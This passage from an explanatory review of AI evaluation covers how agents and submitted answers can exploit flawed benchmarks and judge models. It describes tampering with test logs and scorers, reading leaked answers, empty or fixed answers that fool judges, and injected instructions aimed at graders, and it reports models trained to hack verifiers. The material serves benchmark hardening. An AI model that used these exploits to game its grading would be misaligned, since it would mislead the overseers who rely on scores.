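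The stand-in that answered for WebArena's judge also seems to break the rules, since a tested model does not normally handle requests to the judge. These cases affect the exact scores more than the diagnosis, because MLE-bench's hidden labels can be reconstructed and the browser could reach WebArena's answers.

### Results on ten benchmarks

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and built one main exploit for each.

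| Benchmark | Tasks passed without solving them | What the exploit used |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | A test log that code in the patch could alter |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | A results reader that code in the patch could replace |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | A score file the agent could write |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | Hidden labels recoverable from public data |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | Test programs the agent could replace |
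| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | A download program that the agent could replace before the test set-up used it |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Text and files from the agent's own virtual machine |
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | Answer files the browser could open |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | A scorer that ran the agent's code in its own process |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | A scorer that ran the agent's answer as code |

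Wang and colleagues describe the scores on nine of the ten benchmarks as near-perfect and write that only AgentBench fell below 90%. SkillsBench also fell below 90%, at 89.8%, because nine of its containers failed to start. The exploit scored lower on AgentBench because that benchmark combines several kinds of task with different scorers, and the exploit worked only on the database tasks. The Terminal-Bench result is harder to interpret because the study's list of benchmarks shows 89 tasks, while the detailed results cover 241, perhaps from a different version.

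The study's summary labels isolation failures and trust in untrusted output as main causes of the exploits on four benchmarks each, more than any other flaw. Leaked answers and remote code execution were each a main cause on two, and weak string matching and logic gaps each contributed to the exploits on one. Neither prompt injection nor excessive permissions was a main cause on any benchmark.

In the full list of 219 flaws, most were leaked answers, remote code execution, logic gaps or untrusted output, and isolation failures were less common. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how exploitable a benchmark is. If flaw i affects the set of tasks Tᵢ and the benchmark has N tasks, the share of tasks at risk is |T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ …| / N, where the union counts each task once even if several flaws affect it.

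Suppose a benchmark of 100 tasks has 20 flaws that each affect a different task, and one more that affects all 100 tasks. Fixing the first 20 removes 95% of the flaws, but an agent can still exploit the last one to pass every task. Fixing only the last one leaves 20% of the tasks exploitable. A flaw that affects every task is also usually easier to exploit, because the agent can use the same trick each time without understanding the individual tasks.

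### Three scans by the same team

The ten-benchmark audit was the Berkeley team's third scan, and figures from the three are easy to confuse. The first scan covered 13 benchmarks and produced 45 exploits, some of which worked on only one task. The second covered eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reported that the second scan's exploits scored 100% or nearly 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

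The third scan is the audit that reported 219 flaws and near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. Those flaws come from reading code, so their number is not comparable with the first scan's 45 working exploits. Both scans also cover WebArena, AgentBench, Terminal-Bench, MLE-bench and OSWorld, so adding the totals would count some problems twice.

An exploit's score is the best result the team had achieved so far, and a later attempt can find a better method. OSWorld's rise from 73% to 100% between the scans therefore does not mean that the benchmark became less secure, and the 300 of 903 on AgentBench is a minimum.

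### Whether a possible exploit matters

These results show what a determined attacker could do, but they are weaker evidence of what models actually do. Wang and colleagues did not show that leading models use these exploits in normal runs, and they acknowledge that some might be hard for a model to produce. BenchJack reads the scoring code and prepares its responses in advance, while a tested model usually sees only the task and its working environment.

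*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives an idea of how much that advantage matters. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks by finding shortcuts, without access to the scoring code. On 409 tasks (22%), at least one attempt succeeded. A judge model separated the hacks from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand. The 22% rate is high enough to change a ranking, though it is far below BenchJack's 100% on Terminal-Bench, which has different tasks.

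These models had instructions to cheat, so the 22% figure also measures what is possible. Evaluators also cannot count on the scoring code staying hidden. Houlamy and colleagues assume that an agent may know how a benchmark grades its work, because the code for many benchmarks is public and may be in the model's training data or on a website the agent can visit.

An agent can solve a task honestly even if the task is exploitable. Zheng and colleagues found two runs that received full marks on the same Terminal-Bench 3 task, in which agents had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. One agent solved it from the records, while the other downloaded the hidden answers from a public repository. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes scanning a benchmark to list what it permits from examining the runs to see which openings models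 used.

A hack rate of 100% therefore does not justify lowering a published score, but it does mean that the score alone cannot show that the model did the work. A developer who reports 80% on SWE-bench Verified should also provide the patches, so that others can check whether any interfere with the tests. The objection is weakest when a benchmark is used as a training environment, because training rewards a model for any shortcut it finds.

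### How far to trust the audit

The exploits are better evidence than the list of flaws. Each exploit ran through the benchmark's official scoring process, and anyone with the code can run it again. A coding agent reported the 219 flaws and also rated their severity and decided which tasks they affected. Wang and colleagues give no false alarm rate for them, so the total could include duplicates or harmless code.

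The same coding agent also checked whether the exploits followed the rules, and it let through the MLE-bench download and the stand-in for WebArena's judge. A person who had not built the exploits might have caught both. The published account is also inconsistent about a detail that anyone reproducing the audit would need to know. The main text says BenchJack produced its results inside a Docker sandbox, but the appendix says the team had turned the sandbox off.

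BenchJack can also miss flaws. Zheng and colleagues ran it five times on each of three benchmarks where people had already documented exploits in agents' runs. Across all five runs combined, it identified every step needed for 94% of the exploits on ClawsBench, 25% on SkillsBench and 23% on Terminal-Bench 3. ClawsBench was easy because its 12 tasks are variations on one environment. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figures to BenchJack's fixed list of patterns, which works well only when a benchmark's flaws match it.

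This comparison may be unfair to BenchJack. Zheng and colleagues tested it against their own tool, which found 77% to 100%. They also turned off exploit construction, the stage in which BenchJack checks and improves its ideas, and had to translate its findings into their own categories. However, two people worked on both tools, so the team also had a stake in BenchJack.

On SkillsBench, BenchJack's exploit passed 79 of the 88 tasks, but its scan fully identified only a quarter of the known exploits on the 26 tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied. BenchJack can therefore produce an attack that works and still miss other exploits that a maintainer needs to find. Evaluators should also draw the trust boundary by hand, particularly for parts of a benchmark that BenchJack reports as sound.

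Houlamy and colleagues at the University of Padua and UC San Diego found independent evidence of the underlying problem. They had coding agents devise 429 attacks on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of the attacks, or 54%. DeepSWE, which was not among BenchJack's ten benchmarks, already runs its tests in a separate environment. But it applies the agent's patch there first, so any file the patch adds is present when the tests run.

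## Measuring how accurate and consistent a judge model is

A judge model can be wrong even when the agent it grades can't tamper with it. It can misread an honest answer, and its verdict can depend on irrelevant details, such as where the answer appears in the prompt. Evaluators measure accuracy by having people label a sample of answers and comparing those labels with the judge's verdicts. They measure consistency by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes.

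### Collecting human labels

The labelled answers should be a random sample of the outputs the judge will score in the real evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also advises evaluators to tune the judge on separate data, since a prompt adjusted to fit the labelled answers will look more accurate than it is. The labellers need the same scoring guidance as the judge, but they should not see its verdicts or know which model wrote each answer.

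*CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write code-analysis tools, compared its judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with human labels. Three people independently labelled each of 600 items without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the majority label became the reference.

Having several people label the same answers also shows how much humans agree with each other. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), annotators decided whether a model had held its position or given in under pressure. Two people labelled the same 30 answers, and their agreement was only 0.395 on Cohen's κ, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the people was about the same, at 0.405 to 0.469. A clearer definition of "giving in" would probably help more than a better judge.

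### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people label 100 answers and find that 90 are right. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time, although it can't detect a single error. A second judge produces these verdicts:

| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

It agrees with the people on 85 + 6 = 91 answers, which looks like an improvement of only one point. Cohen's κ, which Zhao and colleagues used to check their issue labels, separates the two judges. In its formula, (p − c)/(1 − c), the observed agreement p is now 0.91, and c is the agreement to expect if the judge accepted and rejected answers at the same rates but at random. The calculation has four steps:

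1. Multiply the shares that the people and the judge accept: 0.90 × 0.89 = 0.801.
2. Multiply the shares that they reject: 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.011.
3. Add the two results to get c = 0.812.
4. Put p and c into the formula: (0.91 − 0.812)/(1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.52.

For the judge that accepts everything, c = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90. This equals p, so κ is 0.

κ also depends on how common wrong answers are. The second judge has a sensitivity of 94% (it accepts 85 of the 90 right answers) and a specificity of 60% (it rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones). With the same two rates but only 2% wrong answers, its κ would fall to about 0.25. In *CheckerBench*, by contrast, the judge matched the people on 92.7% of items and κ was 0.85, because the labels were evenly balanced and chance agreement was only 0.506. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside κ.

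Agreement and κ are also comparable only when they cover the same answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*, including several leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. A likely reason for the gap is that the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while κ seems to include them. Norman and colleagues instead attribute gaps of this size to chance agreement, which they put at about one third, but that rate would give a κ of 0.77.

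The same tests show why a judge needs to be checked on the task it will be used for. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

### Thirteen judges on trivia questions

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a task on which people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and thirteen judges (eleven language models and two string-matching methods) compared the answers with reference answers. In a check on 1,200 answers, individual people agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the study still shows what agreement figures can miss.

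Some judges that agreed with humans over 90% of the time still gave a tested model a score more than 10 points away from the human score. Even the best judges were off by up to 5 points. The judges were good at rejecting answers that named the wrong person or thing, but much worse at rejecting incomplete ones. For example, one incomplete answer to a question about the Tudor monarchs listed "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their regnal numbers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of incomplete answers, compared with 98% of those with a wrong name. Several weaker judges accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as the answer to a trivia question.

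Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's π to Cohen's κ. It uses the same formula but calculates c from the average of the two acceptance rates, so a judge that accepts more answers than people do scores lower than it would on κ. The judge that accepts everything would score −0.05 instead of 0. The paper reports a π of 0.88 for the best judge and 0.96 for people. However, one appendix gives Cohen's formula but labels it Scott's, so it's unclear which one produced the results. The two formulas give similar scores for judges that accept about as many answers as people do.

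A judge with mediocre agreement can still rank models well. One of the string-matching methods, which checked whether the response contained the reference answer, had a π of only 0.64. But its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, because its errors affected all of them in similar ways. The models were also easier to rank because they varied widely in ability, from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. As the Umbrela case showed, a judge can rank a wide range of systems well overall and still fail to order the best ones correctly.

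### How many labels are enough

Evaluators seldom justify the size of their labelled sample, according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a study and advises against using a judge whose κ is below 0.41. But 30 labels are too few to show how well a judge catches errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, the sample contains only about three wrong ones.

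Even the example with 100 labels has only ten wrong answers, of which the judge rejects six. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for a share p measured on n answers:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.6 and n = 10, meaning the judge rejected 6 of 10 wrong answers, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. If it rejected 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%.

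A reasonable target is therefore about 100 labelled answers of the rarer kind, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. When 10% of answers are wrong, reaching that target means labelling about 1,000 at random. Evaluators can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the answers the judge rejected, where wrong answers are more common, as long as they weight each group by its true size when calculating the result.

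### Swapping the order

Most tests for bias need no human labels, so they can use many more answers. The evaluator first repeats identical requests to see how often the verdict changes. This measures noise but not bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, even though it was among the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

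To test for position bias, the evaluator shows the judge two answers, then swaps them and asks again. If the judge chooses the same position both times, its preferred answer has changed, which counts as a flip. If it chooses the first position both times for a share f₁ of pairs and the second position both times for a share f₂, the flip rate is f₁ + f₂. When there are no ties, its net preference for the first position is (f₁ − f₂)/2. Evaluators should report both figures, because a judge with f₁ = f₂ = 15% has no net preference, yet its verdict depends on the order for 30% of pairs.

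Many recent judges do well on the net measure. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, 17 scored below 0.06, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192. Flip rates are less reassuring, with a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to choose between two summaries flipped on 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertising, eight judges had an average error of 31% after a swap.

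Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that order mostly affects pairs of similar quality, and competing summaries of the same text may often be close in quality. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it consistently favoured one position in 795 pairs, and that position was the second in 794 of them.

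Higher flip rates often come from older models. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, flipped its verdict on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found an average of 55.4% for four open-weight model families from 2024. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce a rate of only 50%, so random noise alone can't explain the 55.4% average.

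The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair in both orders and count the result as a tie if its verdict flips. This cancels the bias, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

### Changing the length and formatting

An evaluator can test for length bias by lengthening an answer without adding information and asking the judge for a new verdict. Checking only whether longer answers score higher is less conclusive, because they may be more complete. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after controlling for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it, but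 not for any useful detail in the extra text.

Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used only one prompt for comparing pairs of answers, and they warn against assuming that length bias has gone. The judges in Ansari and colleagues' main test also scored completeness, which may have favoured long answers. Neither result can replace testing the evaluator's own judge prompt on padded answers.

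Formatting can have a larger effect than position. A different paper called *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who rated the same pairs preferred it 57% of the time on average. Formatting can make a text easier to read, so the human figure is the right baseline, but two people rating 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of it.

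These problems appear to persist in newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gave judges twelve bias tests and measured how many more verdicts per 100 changed than chance would explain. The average was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o. The median for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, was 9.7.

With enough data, even a tiny shift becomes statistically significant, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a shift matters. The median 2026 judge counted as biased in six of the twelve tests when the threshold was a shift of 2 verdicts per 100, but in only three when it was 10.

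### Preference for the judge's own answers

A judge that often prefers its own model's answers may be biased, or those answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues separate these explanations by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. For each answer, they take the average rank the seven other judges gave it and subtract the rank its own model gave it. A positive result means the model ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did.

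All eight models had a positive result, with an average of 1.22 places and a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer. Revealing the names slightly reduced the average bias, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style or content.

Counting how often each judge preferred its own answer would have been a misleading measure of bias, because the count also depends on the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the judges as a group also ranked its answers first most often. By the other judges' standard, it ranked its own answers 0.97 places too high. Qwen 3.5 122B preferred its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons because its answers were weak, but it still ranked them 0.73 places too high.

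That standard isn't neutral, because each of the other judges also ranks its own answer higher, which pushes the rest down. If all eight judges do this equally, the effect accounts for an eighth of the measured bias. The doctors' blind review was also unfinished when Ansari and colleagues published their results, so nobody could say which judges were closer to expert opinion.

A judge may favour related models too. Awuni and colleagues used the same approach to compare model families, with judges that never assessed their own output. A simple comparison within each judge's verdicts suggested that the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge didn't favour its own at all. This difference arose mostly because Qwen's answers were strong and Yi's were weak. When the answers were held fixed, Qwen and Yi each received 7.6 points more support from their own family's judge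 than from the others. Across all families, this preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, token by token. Adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%, so familiarity is a plausible cause.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports modest leniency towards the same family among Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human ratings to control for real differences in quality and found no significant effect in any of three families. A judge can also pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) recommends checking how often the judge picks equally wrong answers from another model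 of similar ability.

Judges favor models from their own family often enough that evaluators should choose a judge from outside the model families they are testing. If they can't, they can rescore a sample with an unrelated judge and see whether the ranking changes. Scoring guidance is unlikely to solve the problem, because Ansari and colleagues found almost the same bias with and without it.

### Edits that keep or change the meaning

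*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from RAND, a US research organisation, that automates many of these checks. The tool uses a language model to edit answers whose scores are already known. Some edits, such as adding blank lines, rewording the text or making it longer or shorter, keep the meaning, so the score should stay the same. Others make an answer break the scoring rules, so the verdict should change. Both kinds are necessary, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would pass every test of the first kind.

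For agents, the tool edits individual messages in a transcript, and a person can review the edits before the judge sees them. The tool can also repeat the same request.

The RAND team tested four judges on four benchmarks. The judge decides whether an answer is harmful in FORTRESS and HarmBench, grades school essays from 1 to 6 in PERSUADE, and decides whether an agent carried out a harmful request in AgentHarm. The table gives the share of cases in which each judge returned the expected score, averaged over the tests.

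| Judge | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 62% | 48% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 69% | 61% | 37% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 62% | 53% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 74% | 53% | 91% |

No judge was consistently reliable. Llama 4 Maverick did best overall and was the cheapest. On FORTRESS, when an edit reversed the correct label, the judges were right only half the time on average. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 transcripts with an inserted violation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that should have passed.

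Dev and colleagues call these results preliminary. Most tests used only 10 to 16 samples, so one changed verdict could move a score by six to ten points. They also conclude that layout changes do more damage than rewording, which their figures only partly support. On PERSUADE, judges gave the expected score in 38% of cases when nothing had changed and in 35% to 53% after a layout change. Much of the apparent sensitivity to layout there could be ordinary inconsistency or disagreement with the original grades.

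### Why another study found judges reliable

In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) reached the more favourable conclusion that judge models are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. They tested 37 general-purpose models with five kinds of prompt on 534 examples. Each example required a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether an answer encouraged illegal activity or revealed personal information. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt that asked it to reason step by step, scored 0.96 on F1, which combines precision (the share of answers flagged by the judge that people had also flagged) and recall (the share of answers flagged by people that the judge also flagged). When the 12 best models judged every example five times, agreement between runs was at least 95.5%.

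RAND also tested GPT-4o, which averaged 62% on HarmBench and 70% on FORTRESS. Both results can be right because Biskupski and Kleber measured consistency by repeating exactly the same input at the setting meant to minimise randomness, while RAND's tool changed the input. A judge can be very stable on one wording but give a different verdict on another. Biskupski and Kleber suggest testing rephrased inputs as a next step.

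They also looked for the best pairings of model and prompt, and dropped 25 of the 37 models. They based part of this selection on answers that reappeared in the final test, so the 0.96 is probably a little too high. One person wrote all the labels, so the score measures agreement with that person's reading of the rules. The examples were single exchanges in English and didn't include essays to grade or long agent transcripts.

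Their results support using a carefully chosen judge for simple yes-or-no questions about ordinary answers. When they asked a model to review its own first verdict, accuracy fell for nearly every combination. Evaluators have more reason to run tests like RAND's when they use graded scores or judge agent transcripts or answers in varied formats. Neither study measured how judges respond to answers written to deceive them.

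## Testing a judge model with answers built to fool it

A judge model can agree well with people on ordinary answers and still accept an answer with no content. Models rarely write such answers by accident, so a random sample of outputs rarely reveals this problem unless the evaluator adds them.

Three kinds of answers built to fool the judge are worth adding to the test. An empty answer looks like the start of a solution but stops before giving a result, and it fools a judge that rewards the look of a solution. A fixed answer is the same text submitted for every question. An answer with injected instructions can work because the judge receives its own instructions and the answer it is grading as one stream of text.

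### Answers that stop after the opening

A failed training run exposed the first kind. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The model's answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). Many were only a phrase announcing that a solution would follow, and the judge kept marking them correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders in training, reports that one such phrase came to make up 94% of the outputs.

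Zhao, Liu and colleagues then wrote ten near-empty answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six opening phrases in four languages. They gave these answers to ten existing judges on about 18,000 questions from five datasets, three on mathematics and two on general reasoning. None of the ten answers contains a result, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst answer and dataset |
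|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

In the study's detailed results, GPT-4o's rate reached 35% for the blank space on the school maths problems of GSM8K, though the study's text gives that figure for punctuation alone. The highest rate for an actual punctuation mark was 24.4%, and GPT-4o's worst result, 53.6%, came from an opening phrase.

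A judge that agreed closely with people could still be fooled. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's κ of 0.88, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Acceptance rates also varied greatly between datasets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set and to none of the questions in a general one.

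Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. This lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference, worked much better in mathematics, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. On one of the general reasoning sets, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, and a judge often needs the question there to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

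### Training a judge to reject openings

Zhao, Liu and colleagues repaired the flaw with extra training data. They started from 160,000 graded answers that other researchers had used to train a judge. They drew 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini solve each one step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set, which contained none of the ten test answers.

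The smaller repaired judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It remained accurate on ordinary answers, with a κ of 0.90 against human labels. Training on the fragments explains only part of the low acceptance rate. A judge trained on the original 160,000 examples alone accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case, compared with 12.6% and 31.0% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The trained judges also used a different prompt, which may account for some of their improvement over Qwen2.5-7B.

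A repaired judge should be tested with answers its makers did not think of. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched automatically for short, natural-looking texts that turn a judge's "no" into a "yes". The texts fooled general-purpose judges on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. A question counts towards that percentage if any text in a large pool works on it. For Llama 3.3 70B on one dataset, the pool held 936 texts. If each text worked independently on only 0.5% of questions, at least one would work on 99% of them (1 − 0.995⁹³⁶). The median single text actually worked on 30.3%.

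By the same generous count, Master-RM's rate rose from almost zero to between 2% and 10%, so the repair still mostly worked. When Li, Wu and Liu added the texts to a real but wrong solution, which is closer to what a cheating model might submit, Master-RM accepted none of the results, while other judges accepted up to 58%.

Cleaning the input helped only some judges. Removing every text with special symbols, role markers or verdict words cut how often Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge, was fooled from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words fooled that judge too. Retraining Qwen3-30B on the discovered texts prevented it from rewarding a collapse into empty answers in ten training runs on each of two datasets. With the original judge, five runs collapsed on one dataset and three on the other. But Gupta and Joshi report that a new search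 still found texts that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### How newer judges do

The judges in these studies date mostly from 2024 and 2025. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave judges, including two from 2026, 14 kinds of empty, boastful or manipulative answer to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B accepted essentially only one of the 14 kinds. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one kind on 1.5% of problems, another on 0.4%, and the rest never. A small older judge trained specifically to check maths answers accepted two kinds on more than 60% of problems. All 14 kinds came from earlier publications, so the developers of the newer models could have trained against them.

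Lyu and colleagues also found that their small test model produced such answers on its own in 19 of 174,760 attempts. At that rate, a judge's tendency to accept empty answers hardly affects a model's score unless a developer submits such answers on purpose or training teaches the model to write them.

To see which weakness a model would find in training, the team taught it to produce each of the 14 patterns at a known low rate, then trained it against the judge. They multiplied the rate at which the model produced a pattern by the rate at which the judge accepted it. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes 30% of the time earns 1.2 rewards per 100 answers, while one that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns 0.9. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. In six of those runs, that pattern also had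 the highest acceptance rate. The results come from one model of 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems with whole-number answers, and a larger model may find patterns beyond these 14.

### One answer for every question

A "null model" returns the same text whatever its input. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested null models on several benchmarks in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024). In one of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compared a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. The best null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best verified result for a real model at the time was 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, against 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 8.96.

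Fixed answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful ones imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, so the judge misread where the competing answers began and ended. The framework was built on the wrong assumption that anything laid out like its template came from the evaluator. Imitating the layout was enough to win 76.8% of comparisons after correction for length, and an automatic search for a better opening raised that rate further. The search used other, public instructions, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented the attack. Neither would showing the answers in both orders, because the text worked in either position. The length correction raised the final answer's win rate above its raw 76.9% because the answer was short.

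The exact trick has since become less of a concern than its successors, because anyone who looks at the submissions can spot 805 identical answers, while a model that has learned to please the judge writes a different answer each time. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that researchers trained against a judge that reasons before deciding. The model's outputs also fooled a second judge, which the researchers used as the standard of truth. They won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of one of the benchmarks the null models beat.

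### Answers that give the judge orders

RobustJudge, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, is the broadest test of deliberate attacks. It covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 judge models on eight tasks, including translation, summarising, coding and mathematics. For each task, the team had a small model write a deliberately poor answer, checked by hand that it was poor, and then altered it. Eight of the attacks make a fixed change, such as inserting an instruction or false reasoning. The other seven search automatically for text that raises the score.

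When the judge scores one answer at a time, an attack succeeds if the score rises by any amount after an adjustment for quality. The adjustment is there because an attack might really improve the answer. It subtracts the change in a separate quality measure:

adjusted rise = 0.1 × (change in the judge's score out of 10) − (change in quality, from 0 to 1).

This definition makes it very easy for an attack to count as a success. Suppose the judge gives a poor translation 3 out of 10 both before and after the attack, and the inserted text lowers the quality measure from 0.60 to 0.55. The adjusted rise is 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05, so the attack counts as a success even though the judge's score did not change. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time by this measure, but the average adjusted rise was 0.12, equivalent to about one point out of ten.

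For pairs of answers, an attack succeeds only if the judge fails to prefer the reference answer to the poor one. In the translation task, the most effective attack, which combines several simple injections, succeeded 94.6% of the time on single scores and 51.1% on pairs. The gap is weak evidence of which format is safer, because the single-score rate counts any rise in score, however small, while the pair rate counts only reversed decisions. The 51.1% is still alarming, since a judge choosing at random would fail on 50% of pairs.

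Attacks on pairs worked best on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. They succeeded 62% to 74% of the time on summarising text and describing or writing code, compared with 28% to 31% on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge.

The prompt template, meaning the wording around the answers, changed the results as much as the choice of model, and no template was safe for every judge. One attack succeeded against Mistral-7B on 37.5% of pairs with a plain template and 96.3% with the template from Arena-Hard. The same attack failed completely against Llama 3.1 8B with the Arena-Hard template but succeeded 73.3% of the time with one from Google.

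Li, Xu and colleagues also built a template by changing one component at a time, such as the judge's role or the scoring criteria, and keeping the versions that resisted attacks best. It cut the 96.3% for Mistral-7B to 14.2%. They write that it consistently beat the existing templates, but for OpenChat-3.5, the model they had tuned it on, the average success rate was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for the Arena-Hard template.

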